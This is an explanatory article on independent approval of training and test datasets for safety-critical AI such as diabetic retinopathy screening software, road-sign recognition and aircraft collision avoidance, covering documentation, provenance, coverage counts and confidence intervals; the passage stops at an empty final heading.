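# Institutional approval of training and evaluation datasets before high-stakes deployment

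## What it means to approve a dataset

Approving a dataset means deciding that a specific version of it may be used for a stated purpose. A body outside the organisation that builds the AI system makes this decision, and it must have the power to refuse. The idea applies to systems whose mistakes can kill or seriously harm people, such as software that diagnoses disease or steers a car. These systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so a defect in the examples can become a defect in the system. Developers also use examples to test the system, and bad test data can make a dangerous system look safe. Advocates of dataset approval want an independent body to examine both the training and evaluation data before anyone relies on the system.

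### Training, tuning and test sets

A developer usually splits the available data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. An algorithm compares the model's answer on each example with the recorded answer, then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The developer uses the tuning set to make choices during development, such as when to stop training or how strong a sign of disease must be before the model raises an alarm. The developer uses the test set, often called evaluation data, only to measure the finished model.

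Machine-learning researchers and EU legislators call the tuning set the "validation set". In medicine, "validation" means final testing, which is nearly the opposite. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, addressed this conflict in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency took its definition from a US device regulation, where validation is "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific use. It advised companies not to use the word for training or tuning. The agency had already scheduled most of that regulation to be replaced in February 2026 with one based on an international quality standard. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the coming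 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The double meaning of "validation" can mislead people acting in good faith. A company that reports "97% validation accuracy" may be quoting a score on data it used to adjust the model, while a doctor would read it as the result of a final test.

### Software that refers diabetic patients

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can often save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. Several companies therefore sell software for primary care clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor looking at the pictures.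 *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led the FDA to authorise the first such product, IDx-DR. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial.

A product's intended use is the task, users, population and conditions for which the maker offers it. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use by health care providers to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. This excludes teenagers and anyone already being treated for retinopathy. An intended use can also specify equipment. The FDA's *Indications for Use* for EyeArt, a rival product, lists particular camera models.

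To score the software, researchers need a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. In the IDx-DR trial, certified photographers took a second, wider set of stereoscopic pictures of each patient, and three readers at an outside centre graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's output. This standard can still be wrong. A scan that measures retinal thickness found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but readers had identified it from the photographs in only 6 of them.

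Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects. The readers found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819 patients with usable results, and the software flagged 173 of them, or about 87%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a test correctly clears. The software cleared 556 of the other 621 patients, just under 90%. This rose to 90.7% after the researchers corrected for recruiting extra high-risk patients partway through. In a clinic, these errors would have meant false reassurance for 25 people and an unnecessary specialist referral for 65. The 25 missed cases are more worrying, because people with early retinopathy often notice nothing wrong.

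Those figures cover only the people included in the analysis. Another 73 people completed the trial but had no usable result. Nearly half of them had cloudy lenses or lenses that the graders could not assess, compared with about a tenth of the patients in the analysis. This is a problem of representativeness, which is the extent to which a dataset includes the people, equipment and conditions of the intended use.

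Leakage happens when information from the test set reaches the model or its developers before the test. Suppose a company puts an image of a patient's left eye in the training set and an image of the right eye in the test set. Because the two eyes resemble each other, training gives the model some information about the test image. Developers can also cause leakage by repeatedly adjusting the model and rerunning the test until the score looks good. IDx guarded against this by hiring a contractor to lock the software before the trial and keep the images and results from the company until the data were final. Keeping test data where the developer cannot see them is called sequestration.

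An almost identical version of the software had earlier reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and his co-authors had expected a drop. In the laboratory study, the graders had worked from the same flat photographs as the software, so they could miss the same things. In the clinics, staff with four hours' training took the pictures, and the researchers enrolled patients as they came instead of drawing on an existing collection. A reader who saw only the two percentages could not tell that the test data had changed much more than the software.

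### Documenting, auditing and approving

People often run together four acts that have different consequences.

Documenting a dataset means recording what it contains and its provenance, which is where the data came from and how they were processed. Developers normally do this themselves. A company might record that its photographs came from four eye hospitals and that its staff removed the blurred ones. Such a record can be complete and accurate even if the data are useless for their intended use.

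Auditing a dataset means checking it. An outside specialist might regrade 500 of the photographs and report that 6% of the labels look wrong. The company can act on that finding or ignore it.

Approving a dataset for a purpose requires someone to decide whether 6% is too many for that use and to take responsibility for the decision. They can approve the dataset, with or without conditions, or reject it.

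Approving the finished product is a wider judgement that covers the model, the camera, the instructions and the people who will use them. This is what the FDA does. Its reviewers examine how a company collected and handled its training and test data as part of judging whether the device is safe and effective, but they don't approve the dataset separately. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, for example, it did not declare the million or so image fragments used to develop it fit for anyone else's software. The two kinds of approval can easily differ, since a sound set of photographs can be used in a badly built model, and strong trial results can persuade a regulator to accept a product with limited training data.

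### Approved for what?

Approval of a dataset should name the use it covers, because a dataset that suits one use may not suit another. For example, 10,000 retinal photographs from a large eye hospital, where trained photographers used a desktop camera and drops to widen the patients' pupils, could be a perfectly good test set for software that the same hospital plans to use. But they would be little help in predicting how the software would perform if a company sold it to village clinics, where a health worker would use a cheap camera, without drops, in a bright room.

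Some field evidence supports this. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial products on 250 people at a primary health centre and a hospital clinic in northern India, using a low-cost camera. At the health centre, the windows of a room had to be sealed so that patients' pupils would widen enough for a usable picture. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. One product flagged 89% of eyes, while the human grader found disease in about 27%. Another product, which had FDA approval, dropped out after interim results showed low specificity, so American approval did not guarantee good results in Punjab. Results varied between products as well as between settings, so the camera and the clinic do not fully explain the poor performance.

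Software trained on images from one camera can still work on images from another. In *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) photographed the same 367 patients with a desktop and a portable camera, which differed in resolution and field of view. Software trained on desktop images graded 77.8% of the desktop pictures correctly and 75.9% of the portable ones, a gap well within the margin of error. Whether data from one setting is suitable for another is an empirical question.

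Some manufacturers already test each camera separately. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written largely by staff of the product's maker, reports 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity for AEYE-DS with a desktop camera. The researchers then photographed 317 of the same people with a handheld camera, and later ran a handheld study on a new group, with similar results. The paper's total of 1,210 patients appears to count the 317 twice. The company behind IDx-DR also ran a new study, at eight primary care sites, when it paired a newer version with a handheld camera whose pictures have less contrast and show less of the retina. Its researchers describe the study in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

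The population matters even if accuracy holds steady. The share of referrals that turn out to be correct depends on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the disease:

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the desktop study of AEYE-DS, 12.3% of patients had the disease, and 60% of the software's referrals were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 25% of referrals would be correct in a population where 3% have the disease. A hospital with eye specialists on site could accept three unnecessary referrals out of four, but the same software might do more harm than good for villagers who live a day's journey from the nearest eye doctor.

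### The case for approval, and the case against

Regulators in different industries get involved at different stages of development. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration gets involved early in the development of an aircraft system, while the road safety regulator usually gets involved near the end of a car's development. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes these differences and finds that existing government guidance on AI is not enough on its own for safety-critical systems. The report, from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls for manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. It suggests institutional review boards as a model. These are ethics committees that review experiments on people before they start and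 again as they proceed. The report also calls for the public to know which data sources were used to train the systems around them. These recommendations support review before use and openness about data, but they do not include approval of datasets, which needs a separate argument.

The best argument for approving a dataset before deployment starts with defects that ordinary testing can miss. Suppose all the diseased eyes in a dataset were photographed with one camera and all the healthy eyes with another. The model may learn to tell the cameras apart instead of recognizing disease. If the test set has the same flaw, the model will score very well, and the FDA warns that such a false shortcut is then particularly hard to detect. Someone checking the camera records before launch could find the flaw in an afternoon, and the company could fix it by collecting more photographs. If the flaw is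 found only after launch, the company has to withdraw the software, retrain it and test it again, and somebody has to trace the patients who were wrongly told their eyes were healthy, some of whom may have lost sight that treatment could have saved.

Developers acting in good faith also have reasons not to test more thoroughly. Every extra clinic in a test adds expense and time. Harder test data tend to lower the score, and a buyer comparing two brochures cannot easily tell a hard test from an easy one. The firm pays for careful testing immediately, while most of the harm from careless testing falls on patients. IDx did submit to a sealed test, but it had to satisfy the FDA, which had a say in the design. This argument rests on incentives and repair costs rather than measured savings, and it will be stronger in some industries than in others.

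Approval takes time and money, favours large firms that can afford the paperwork, and delays software that could reach patients who now get no eye examinations. A dataset can also pass every check and still produce a dangerous model, so it might do more good to spend the same effort testing the finished product and monitoring it in use.

### From submission to later changes

To seek approval, the retinal-software company would first submit its data, or access to them, with a record of where the data came from and a statement of the intended use. The approver would then check whether the patients and cameras resemble those of the village clinics, whether another grader would label the images the same way, whether any patient appears in both the training and test sets, and whether the developers could have seen the test data.

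The body might then accept the data, refuse them, or accept them for a narrower use than the company wanted, such as with desktop cameras only. People disagree about who should make that decision, and the candidates range from government agencies to private assessors. In the European Union, some outside assessors can already withhold the certificate a product needs.

The decision also has to apply to a particular model. Approval of version 3 of the photographs means little if the company trained its software on version 4. For devices, the FDA wants to know about any difference between the version a company tested and the version it releases, partly to make sure nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test data.

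Finally, data and models change. The National Academies committee noted that most safety regimes already require manufacturers to retest and recertify a system when they alter it. Doing that for every small update would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which a company lists the changes it expects to make and, once the agency has authorised the plan, can make them without a new application. A dataset approver could similarly agree in advance to let a company add photographs from new clinics to the training set if they come from the same camera, but require a new application if the camera is different.

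## The documents an approver would read

To judge 80,000 retinal photographs, an approver needs both the photographs and a written file explaining where they came from, who graded them and which ones the company threw away. Section VIII of the FDA's draft guidance is a good model for this file. It lists what a company should tell the agency about its training and test data. The list is not binding, and the agency wrote it for reviewing products, but someone approving a dataset would want nearly everything on it.

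### Item by item

The FDA asks for the name of every clinic or hospital that supplied data, the dates of collection, the rules for including and excluding patients, and the size of each dataset. The company should identify each site in the same way throughout the application, so that a reviewer can follow one hospital's images from collection to test results. If the company reused an existing database, it should explain why that database suits the product. If it used synthetic (artificially generated) data, it should explain how it made them. Names and dates are useful partly because an outsider can check them, for example by phoning a hospital to ask whether it owned a particular camera in 2021.

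Cleaning rules differ for training and test data. A company can remove duplicate, incomplete or incorrect records from the training set as long as it describes what it did. It should process test data only in ways that match what the software will encounter in use. If staff delete the blurred photographs from a test set, the score will not reflect how the software performs in a clinic, where some photographs will be blurred.

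The company explains how it determined the correct answer for each patient (the reference standard), how uncertain that answer is, and what it did when the answer was unclear or missing. If doctors supplied the answers, the FDA also asks how many doctors there were, what qualifications they had, what information they could see, and how much their gradings varied.

Annotators are the people who label the data. The company describes their expertise, the instructions they receive, and its plan for dealing with labels that turn out to be wrong. The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions.

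Under storage, the company describes its security and its version control, a record of changes that lets someone retrieve the data as of an earlier date. It then explains how it divided the development data between training and tuning, and how it kept the test data from the developers. The FDA generally expects test data to come from different sites than the training data.

The longest part covers representativeness. The company describes the severity of disease, the patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, and the equipment and conditions under which the data were collected, then breaks down the results by group. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for clinical testing. If the company lacks some of this information, it should explain why and justify using the data anyway.

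Developers often start from a model that somebody else has trained, and in the next part of the guidance the FDA asks which dataset that model learned from. Otherwise a company could describe its own photographs in detail and leave out millions of other pictures that shaped the software.

### A specimen file

Below is a short file for a company that wants to sell its retinal software to village clinics. All the entries are invented.

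| Item | What the company writes | What an approver might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Referral of adults with diabetes at village clinics, using a portable camera without pupil-widening drops | Who will take the pictures? |
| Training data | 82,000 photographs of 21,000 patients at four named eye hospitals, January 2019 to June 2023 | Had these patients already noticed problems with their sight? |
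| Test data | 2,600 photographs of 1,300 patients at five named village clinics, March to August 2025; 118 patients had disease needing referral | How many patients did staff turn away? |
| Cleaning | Staff removed 6,100 blurred photographs and 900 duplicates from the training set, and nothing from the test set | What does the software do with a blurred picture? |
| Reference standard | Two ophthalmologists graded each test patient from wider photographs taken with drops; a third settled disagreements, which affected 9% of patients | Could the graders see the software's answers? |
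| Annotators | Fourteen optometrists labelled the training set, one per photograph | How often would a second optometrist disagree? |
| Storage and versions | Version 3, unchanged since 2 February 2025 | Do the training records name the same version? |
| Separation | No site supplied both training and test data; a contractor held the test photographs | Could one patient have visited both a hospital and a clinic? |
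| Representativeness | All training pictures came from desktop cameras, with drops; one hospital did not record age (17% of patients) | Why are there no training pictures from the portable camera? |
| Earlier training | The company started from a public model trained on everyday photographs | Which model, and which photographs? |

Within a few minutes of opening this file, an approver could see the need to ask about the camera. The missing training pictures might not matter, because software sometimes works well with a new camera and the company did test in the right clinics.

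### A real file with a gap in it

*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a smartphone-based camera and its built-in software at a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. The paper describes its test data carefully, giving the camera model, software version and start date. It also explains that two optometrists graded the pictures without seeing the software's output, and that a senior specialist settled disagreements.

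Those details show how little evidence supports the reported sensitivity of 90.9%. Only 11 of the 1,198 people in the analysis had disease that needed referral, and the software detected 10 of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 100%. About a quarter of the enrolled adults had no image that could be scored, mostly because of cataracts or poor image quality.

The manufacturer told the researchers that it had trained the software on more than 200,000 retinal images, including established collections such as EyePACS. But the breakdown by age, sex and ethnicity was proprietary, and the researchers could not fully obtain it, so they couldn't properly compare their Liberian patients with the people in the training data. They reported no known overlap between the two groups, which is easy to believe because this version of the software came out in November 2024 and they began enrolling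 patients in July 2025. With an older test set, they would have had to rely much more on the manufacturer's word about overlap.

The software has EU certification and is registered in Singapore, so regulators may have seen more than the researchers did. A company can have good commercial reasons to keep details of its data from the public, but much weaker ones to keep them from an approver bound by confidentiality.

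### From datasheets to machine-readable records

Researchers proposed similar files years before the FDA drafted its list. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed Data Statements in 2018, to record whose speech or writing a language dataset contains. Datasheets for Datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a questionnaire about why and how someone made a dataset and what its limitations are. The Dataset Nutrition Label condenses such information into a summary that users can read quickly, and Data Cards organise the information around what a user needs to know before choosing a dataset. For health data, an international group published the STANDING Together recommendations in 2024, with particular attention to patient groups that a dataset leaves out.

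Most of these formats produce prose, which takes time to write and is hard to compare by computer. Croissant, a newer format, puts the information into fixed fields that software can read. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version as having 10 core fields, such as name and licence, and 20 "responsible AI" fields on topics such as collection, labelling and limitations. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026.

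Fixed fields make blanks easy to spot, but people can still interpret the same field differently. When Arda and colleagues had volunteers check entries against the original papers, agreement on the "publisher" field was slightly worse than chance. Some took it to mean the website hosting the data, while others took it to mean the conference or the authors' employer. An approver would need to define each field before comparing one company's answers with another's.

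There is also a case for asking for much less. In *Policy Questions Blog 1*, remarks for a panel of a US government advisory committee, Hugging Face proposed that developers of every AI system should at least list their datasets, with sizes and purposes, and state where the data came from and under what conditions. The company runs a popular website for sharing models and datasets, many made by volunteers who could not manage a long form. It favoured requiring more for sensitive uses, which would surely include diagnosing eye disease.

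### How completely people fill in the forms

Voluntary documentation is patchy. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of March 2023. Only 7,433 (31%) had a non-empty dataset card, the site's standard description page, though those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

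More recent figures show that documentation is often incomplete. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 12.9% of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets had a label for their intended task. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines automatically generated lists of each model's components. Of roughly 98,000 lists, 39% contained at least some information about datasets and 17% mentioned technical limitations.

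Academic papers do better. Arda and colleagues found that 602 papers introducing datasets covered an average of 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. More than 90% discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% gave collection dates, which an approver could verify. The average is approximate because an AI model filled in the fields for 500 papers without human review. For the 102 papers that people checked, the average was 21.7.

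Licences are in a worse state. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that traces where AI training data come from, found that many datasets had no explicit licence and that some labels allowed more than the original source did. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets whose labels allowed almost any use, and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text and only 2.3% had both that text and a copyright notice. Missing paperwork doesn't mean the owner objects, but an owner who does can have the data taken down, and then nobody can recheck what the approver approved.

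These studies mostly measure what people do when little depends on the result. A company that cannot sell its product until the form is complete would try much harder. The figures are better evidence about the public datasets the company might have built on, whose creators may never have recorded what the approver wants to know.

### Data that nobody can trace

Some widely used health datasets have no known origin. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) investigated a stroke dataset and a diabetes dataset from Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share data. They found no information about when, where, why or how the data were collected, yet 125 studies had used the datasets to build models that predict a patient's risk of disease. They also found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical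 device patent cited one.

Basic checks would have revealed problems with the datasets described in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). The datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual in real hospital data. When critics challenged one study, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted the study because its authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy. Two months after that exchange became public, Retraction Watch found a new paper whose authors defended using the stroke data on the grounds that more than 100 articles had used them, a number they had taken from the research exposing the problem.

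Popularity is therefore poor evidence of quality, and an approver should not accept "widely used" as an answer about where a dataset came from. Approvers can't rely on repositories to establish provenance either. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it depends on users to report provenance, and that such datasets are not meant as primary evidence for medical research. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle removed a separate collection of supposed stroke photographs, which included pictures of celebrities, on intellectual property grounds. Critics had pointed out months earlier that the pictures came with no confirmed diagnoses.

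A dataset can pair real images with invented labels, so a file that documents only the images could look sound to an approver. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers that apparently relied on real fingerprint images with no record of anyone's blood type.

### The developer's own account

The main objection to these documents is that the developer writes them. Several studies that used the Kaggle stroke data named different sources for it, including clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, and electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, who helped investigate the data, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying".

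Defenders of written submissions reply that lying to an approver is risky. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. A private approver would need a contract or a new law to create a similar threat. In both cases, the threat works best when the file contains specific claims. An approver can check the name of a hospital and a range of dates with a phone call, but would find it hard to disprove a phrase like "prestigious healthcare organisations".

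Liability helps much less when a company doesn't know where its data came from. A company that bought its photographs from a broker might repeat a false history in good faith, or it might truthfully write "unknown." The approver can refuse data of unknown origin. A false history is harder to deal with, which is a good reason for the approver to contact the hospitals and examine the data directly, as drug regulators sometimes do. An approver who handles many applications would also be more likely than a journal editor to notice three companies giving three different origins for the same dataset.

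### Certificates in place of prose

*SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing descriptions of computer code datasets with test results. The proposal is still a research plan. The 18 researchers and engineers interviewed for the paper described teams abandoning flawed datasets without warning anyone else.

Under SIEVE, whoever wants a dataset certified submits an exact version of it, a list of properties it should have, and a program that checks each property. They also set a tolerance, the highest error rate they will accept. A publicly recorded random number determines which items to check, so the owner can't pick the good ones. Volunteers run the checks, and arbiters repeat them and publish a "Confidence Card" with the number of items checked, the number of failures, and a range for the true error rate. The dataset passes if the whole range is within the tolerance and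 fails if the whole range is above it. Otherwise, checking continues.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the checkers decided in advance how many items to examine. If they keep looking at the result and stop when it happens to be good, the interval becomes misleading. SIEVE uses a wider range that stays valid whenever they stop. After *t* checks with a failure rate of *p*, the upper limit *u* is the rate above *p* that satisfies:

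t × [p ln(p/u) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − u))] = ln(2 log₂(2t)/δ)

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, 0.05 for 95% confidence. In Mbodji and colleagues' example, 7 of 2,500 items fail and the tolerance is 0.5%. They report an upper limit of 0.48%, so the dataset passes. But their formula gives an upper limit of about 0.83%, and even an ordinary exact interval reaches 0.58%, so the dataset should not have passed yet. At the same failure rate, the checkers would need to check about 11,000 items to pass it.

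In a set of retinal photographs, for example, a program could easily confirm that each file opens and records a camera model. Checking whether a diagnosis is right takes a specialist, and 11,000 second opinions would be expensive, so an approver would probably have to accept a looser tolerance for labels.

SIEVE also tests items one at a time. A program that checks a single photograph can't detect whether the same patient's other eye is in the test set, so the approver would need to search the training and test sets together. The program also can't confirm that the photograph came from the hospital named in the file, which would require the hospital's own records.

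## Checking that the data match the intended use

A dataset can have complete documentation and a known origin and still leave out the people the software is meant for. To check for this, an approver breaks the intended use into attributes, such as patients' ages and the type of camera, and counts the cases in each combination. If a combination has too few cases, the company must collect more data or accept a narrower use.

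### A coverage table

The company in the specimen file has test photographs of 1,300 patients from village clinics, 118 of whom had disease needing referral. The approver starts by listing anything about the patients, equipment, site and working conditions that could change the software's output. Suppose the list contains only the patient's age, whether the lens of the eye is cloudy, and whether staff could darken the room. Cloudy lenses have already caused problems in the IDx-DR trial, as have bright rooms in northern India.

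The table below sorts the patients into 12 combinations, or cells. The figures are invented, and those in brackets are the numbers of patients with disease needing referral.

| Patients | Darkened room | Bright room |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, clear lens | 150 (6) | 60 (2) |
| Under 40, cloudy lens | 4 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 40 to 59, clear lens | 420 (32) | 150 (11) |
| 40 to 59, cloudy lens | 45 (6) | 11 (1) |
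| 60 or over, clear lens | 230 (28) | 75 (9) |
| 60 or over, cloudy lens | 125 (19) | 30 (4) |

The empty cell probably matters little, because few people under 40 have cloudy lenses. The bottom right cell is more worrying, because village clinics may see many older patients with cloudy lenses in bright rooms, and the test included only four such patients with the disease. To decide which gaps matter, the approver needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as clinic records, of how often each combination occurs in the clinics.

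The company could fill the gap by photographing more people. If 4 in 30 have the disease, as in the table, it would need about 225 patients to find 30 cases. Alternatively, the approver could limit the approval to clinics that can darken a room, which might require each clinic to buy a blind. Excluding everyone with a cloudy lens would be a worse option, because staff would have to send all those patients to a specialist anyway.

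The approver can't include every attribute. Adding two camera models and five clinics to this table would split the 118 diseased patients across 120 cells. Someone who knows eye disease has to choose the few attributes most likely to matter.

The training set needs a similar count. If it lacks older patients in bright rooms, the software may perform badly on them, and testing will reveal the problem only if the test set includes such patients.

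### How many cases are enough

A cell with a few patients in it can still say very little. Suppose the software detects 27 of the 30 diseased patients in a subgroup, for a sensitivity of 90%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true sensitivities that fit this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share detected, *n* is the number of diseased patients, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 74% to 97% for 27 out of 30, and from about 86% to 93% for 270 out of 300. An approver who requires a sensitivity of at least 85% could accept the result from 300 patients but not the one from 30, even though both companies would advertise 90%. If the software detected all four patients in the worrying cell above, the interval would run from 51% to 100%.

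An approver who looks at many subgroups will see some odd results by chance. Out of 20 intervals at 95% confidence, about one will miss the true value. A bad result in a single subgroup is therefore a reason to collect more cases from that subgroup before drawing a conclusion.

The rule of three estimates how many test cases are needed to support a claim that failures are very rare. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* of roughly 3/p. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

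It is hard to collect independent test cases. A car that films one stop sign for 20 seconds may record 600 frames, but those frames are much closer to one independent case than to 600. The cases also have to come from the intended use, since 30,000 successes on sunny roads are almost no evidence of how well the car drives in snow.

### Road signs

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, is an international specification for AI safety in cars. It requires developers to trace each requirement for the data back to a safety requirement for the AI system, and to look for gaps in the data that could lead to a violation of that safety requirement. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to software that reads road signs for a self-driving car in Britain.

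The example starts with a safety requirement that the software detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Hawkins then lists six conditions that could make this harder: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign, and objects hiding part of it. Each has three or four levels, and the data must represent every viable combination.

This requirement is hard to meet because the levels form 1,728 combinations and the dataset has 43 types of sign, which makes up to 74,304 cells for about 52,000 images. Some combinations are impossible, and Hawkins merges some rare signs into one type, but a developer checking every combination would almost certainly still find many empty cells.

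Hawkins reports only one shortage in these conditions, heavy rain, which the developer fills with artificial images. The accompanying table has columns for rain, fog and glare, but they contain dashes instead of counts. An approver would need these counts, including counts for combinations of conditions, because a dataset can have many images of rain and many of darkness but none of rain in the dark. Counting the artificial images separately would also be sensible, since software that copes with simulated rain may still fail in real rain.

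The photographs come from Germany, so the developer deletes signs that British roads don't have. The dataset still lacks signs that appear only in Britain.

Minimum totals are easier to check than combinations, but a dataset can meet them without covering the conditions in which it will be used. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, describes a dataset without night images as incomplete if the car will drive at night. Yet one of its sample requirements is for at least 10,000 fully labelled images, which a developer could meet with 10,000 labelled daytime images. The paper also asks reviewers to confirm that the number is adequate for the operating conditions, so catching such a gap depends on how carefully they check.

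### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a similar count in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, in which an applicant can divide the operating conditions into cells and count the data points in each. EASA calls this kind of coverage "completeness". It uses "representativeness" more narrowly than the rest of this discussion, to mean that the data follow the right distribution. To check this, an applicant might compare the spread of altitudes in the dataset with the spread expected in service.

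Matching real-world proportions can conflict with including enough dangerous cases. If one flight in 100,000 involves a dangerous encounter, a dataset with realistic proportions will contain hardly any. A developer can collect extra dangerous cases and then correct for their overrepresentation when estimating overall performance, as the IDx-DR researchers did with high-risk patients.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) counts the combinations of conditions for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The paper describes each encounter by five variables: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, the seconds left until the two are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into small ranges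 produces 55,296,000 combinations.

They then reduced the number. They ignored the previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft was flying level, which left 192,000 combinations. Next they removed encounters in which the aircraft were too far apart vertically to collide in time. With *τ* seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is:

h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

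The aircraft's maximum vertical speed is 53.3 feet per second, and a separation of 100 feet counts as a near collision, so with 10 seconds left, a gap of more than about 633 feet is safe. Encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically were also removed, leaving 76,416 combinations.

Their existing dataset had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.62%. This is unsurprising because nobody had designed the data for coverage, but it shows that a dataset can have many rows and still miss most combinations. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations, and this costs far less than finding new patients.

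An approver should examine the reductions as closely as the final percentage. Real aircraft do not always fly level, so even 100% coverage would leave out encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. An aircraft that is moving away can also reverse direction, perhaps on the system's advice. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it contains a single data point, even if the system gave the wrong advice there. They say that coverage has to come with separate tests of behaviour.

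Counting works less well for photographs and speech, which have no short list of variables. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study for EASA by Airbus Protect and two French partners, tested methods for assessing completeness and representativeness on aviation data. It concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need expert analysis. An approver in aviation would therefore use the numbers to support a judgement.

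EASA's 2024 document is guidance that describes its methods as "anticipated" ways of complying. The agency has since begun making rules on the subject. In response to the EU's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation.

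### Fitting the use to the data

Instead of collecting data to match a use, a developer can work out what use the existing data support. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to calculate this. Each condition in the data gets a score function, which equals 1 at that exact condition and falls towards 0 as conditions become less similar. For a new condition *x*, the method combines the scores from all *N* recorded conditions:

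α(x) = 1 − [1 − α₁(x)] × [1 − α₂(x)] × … × [1 − α_N(x)]

The new condition is within the permitted use if α(x) reaches a threshold. If two recorded conditions each score 0.6 and the others score almost nothing, α(x) is 0.84, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. The developer sets the threshold using data held back for the purpose, and the method excludes any condition already known to be unacceptable from the permitted use.

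For the retinal software, the conditions might be the patient's age and the brightness of the room. Clinic staff couldn't use the formula directly, but the company could build a light meter into the camera and have the software block results when the room is too bright.

The method shows which cases the data cover, but the software may still perform badly on them. A company could also benefit from collecting easy cases and calling them the intended use. An approver who agrees to a narrow use should therefore ask who is left out. If those people are the main reason for buying the software, refusing approval may be more honest than approving a narrow use.

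### Confounders

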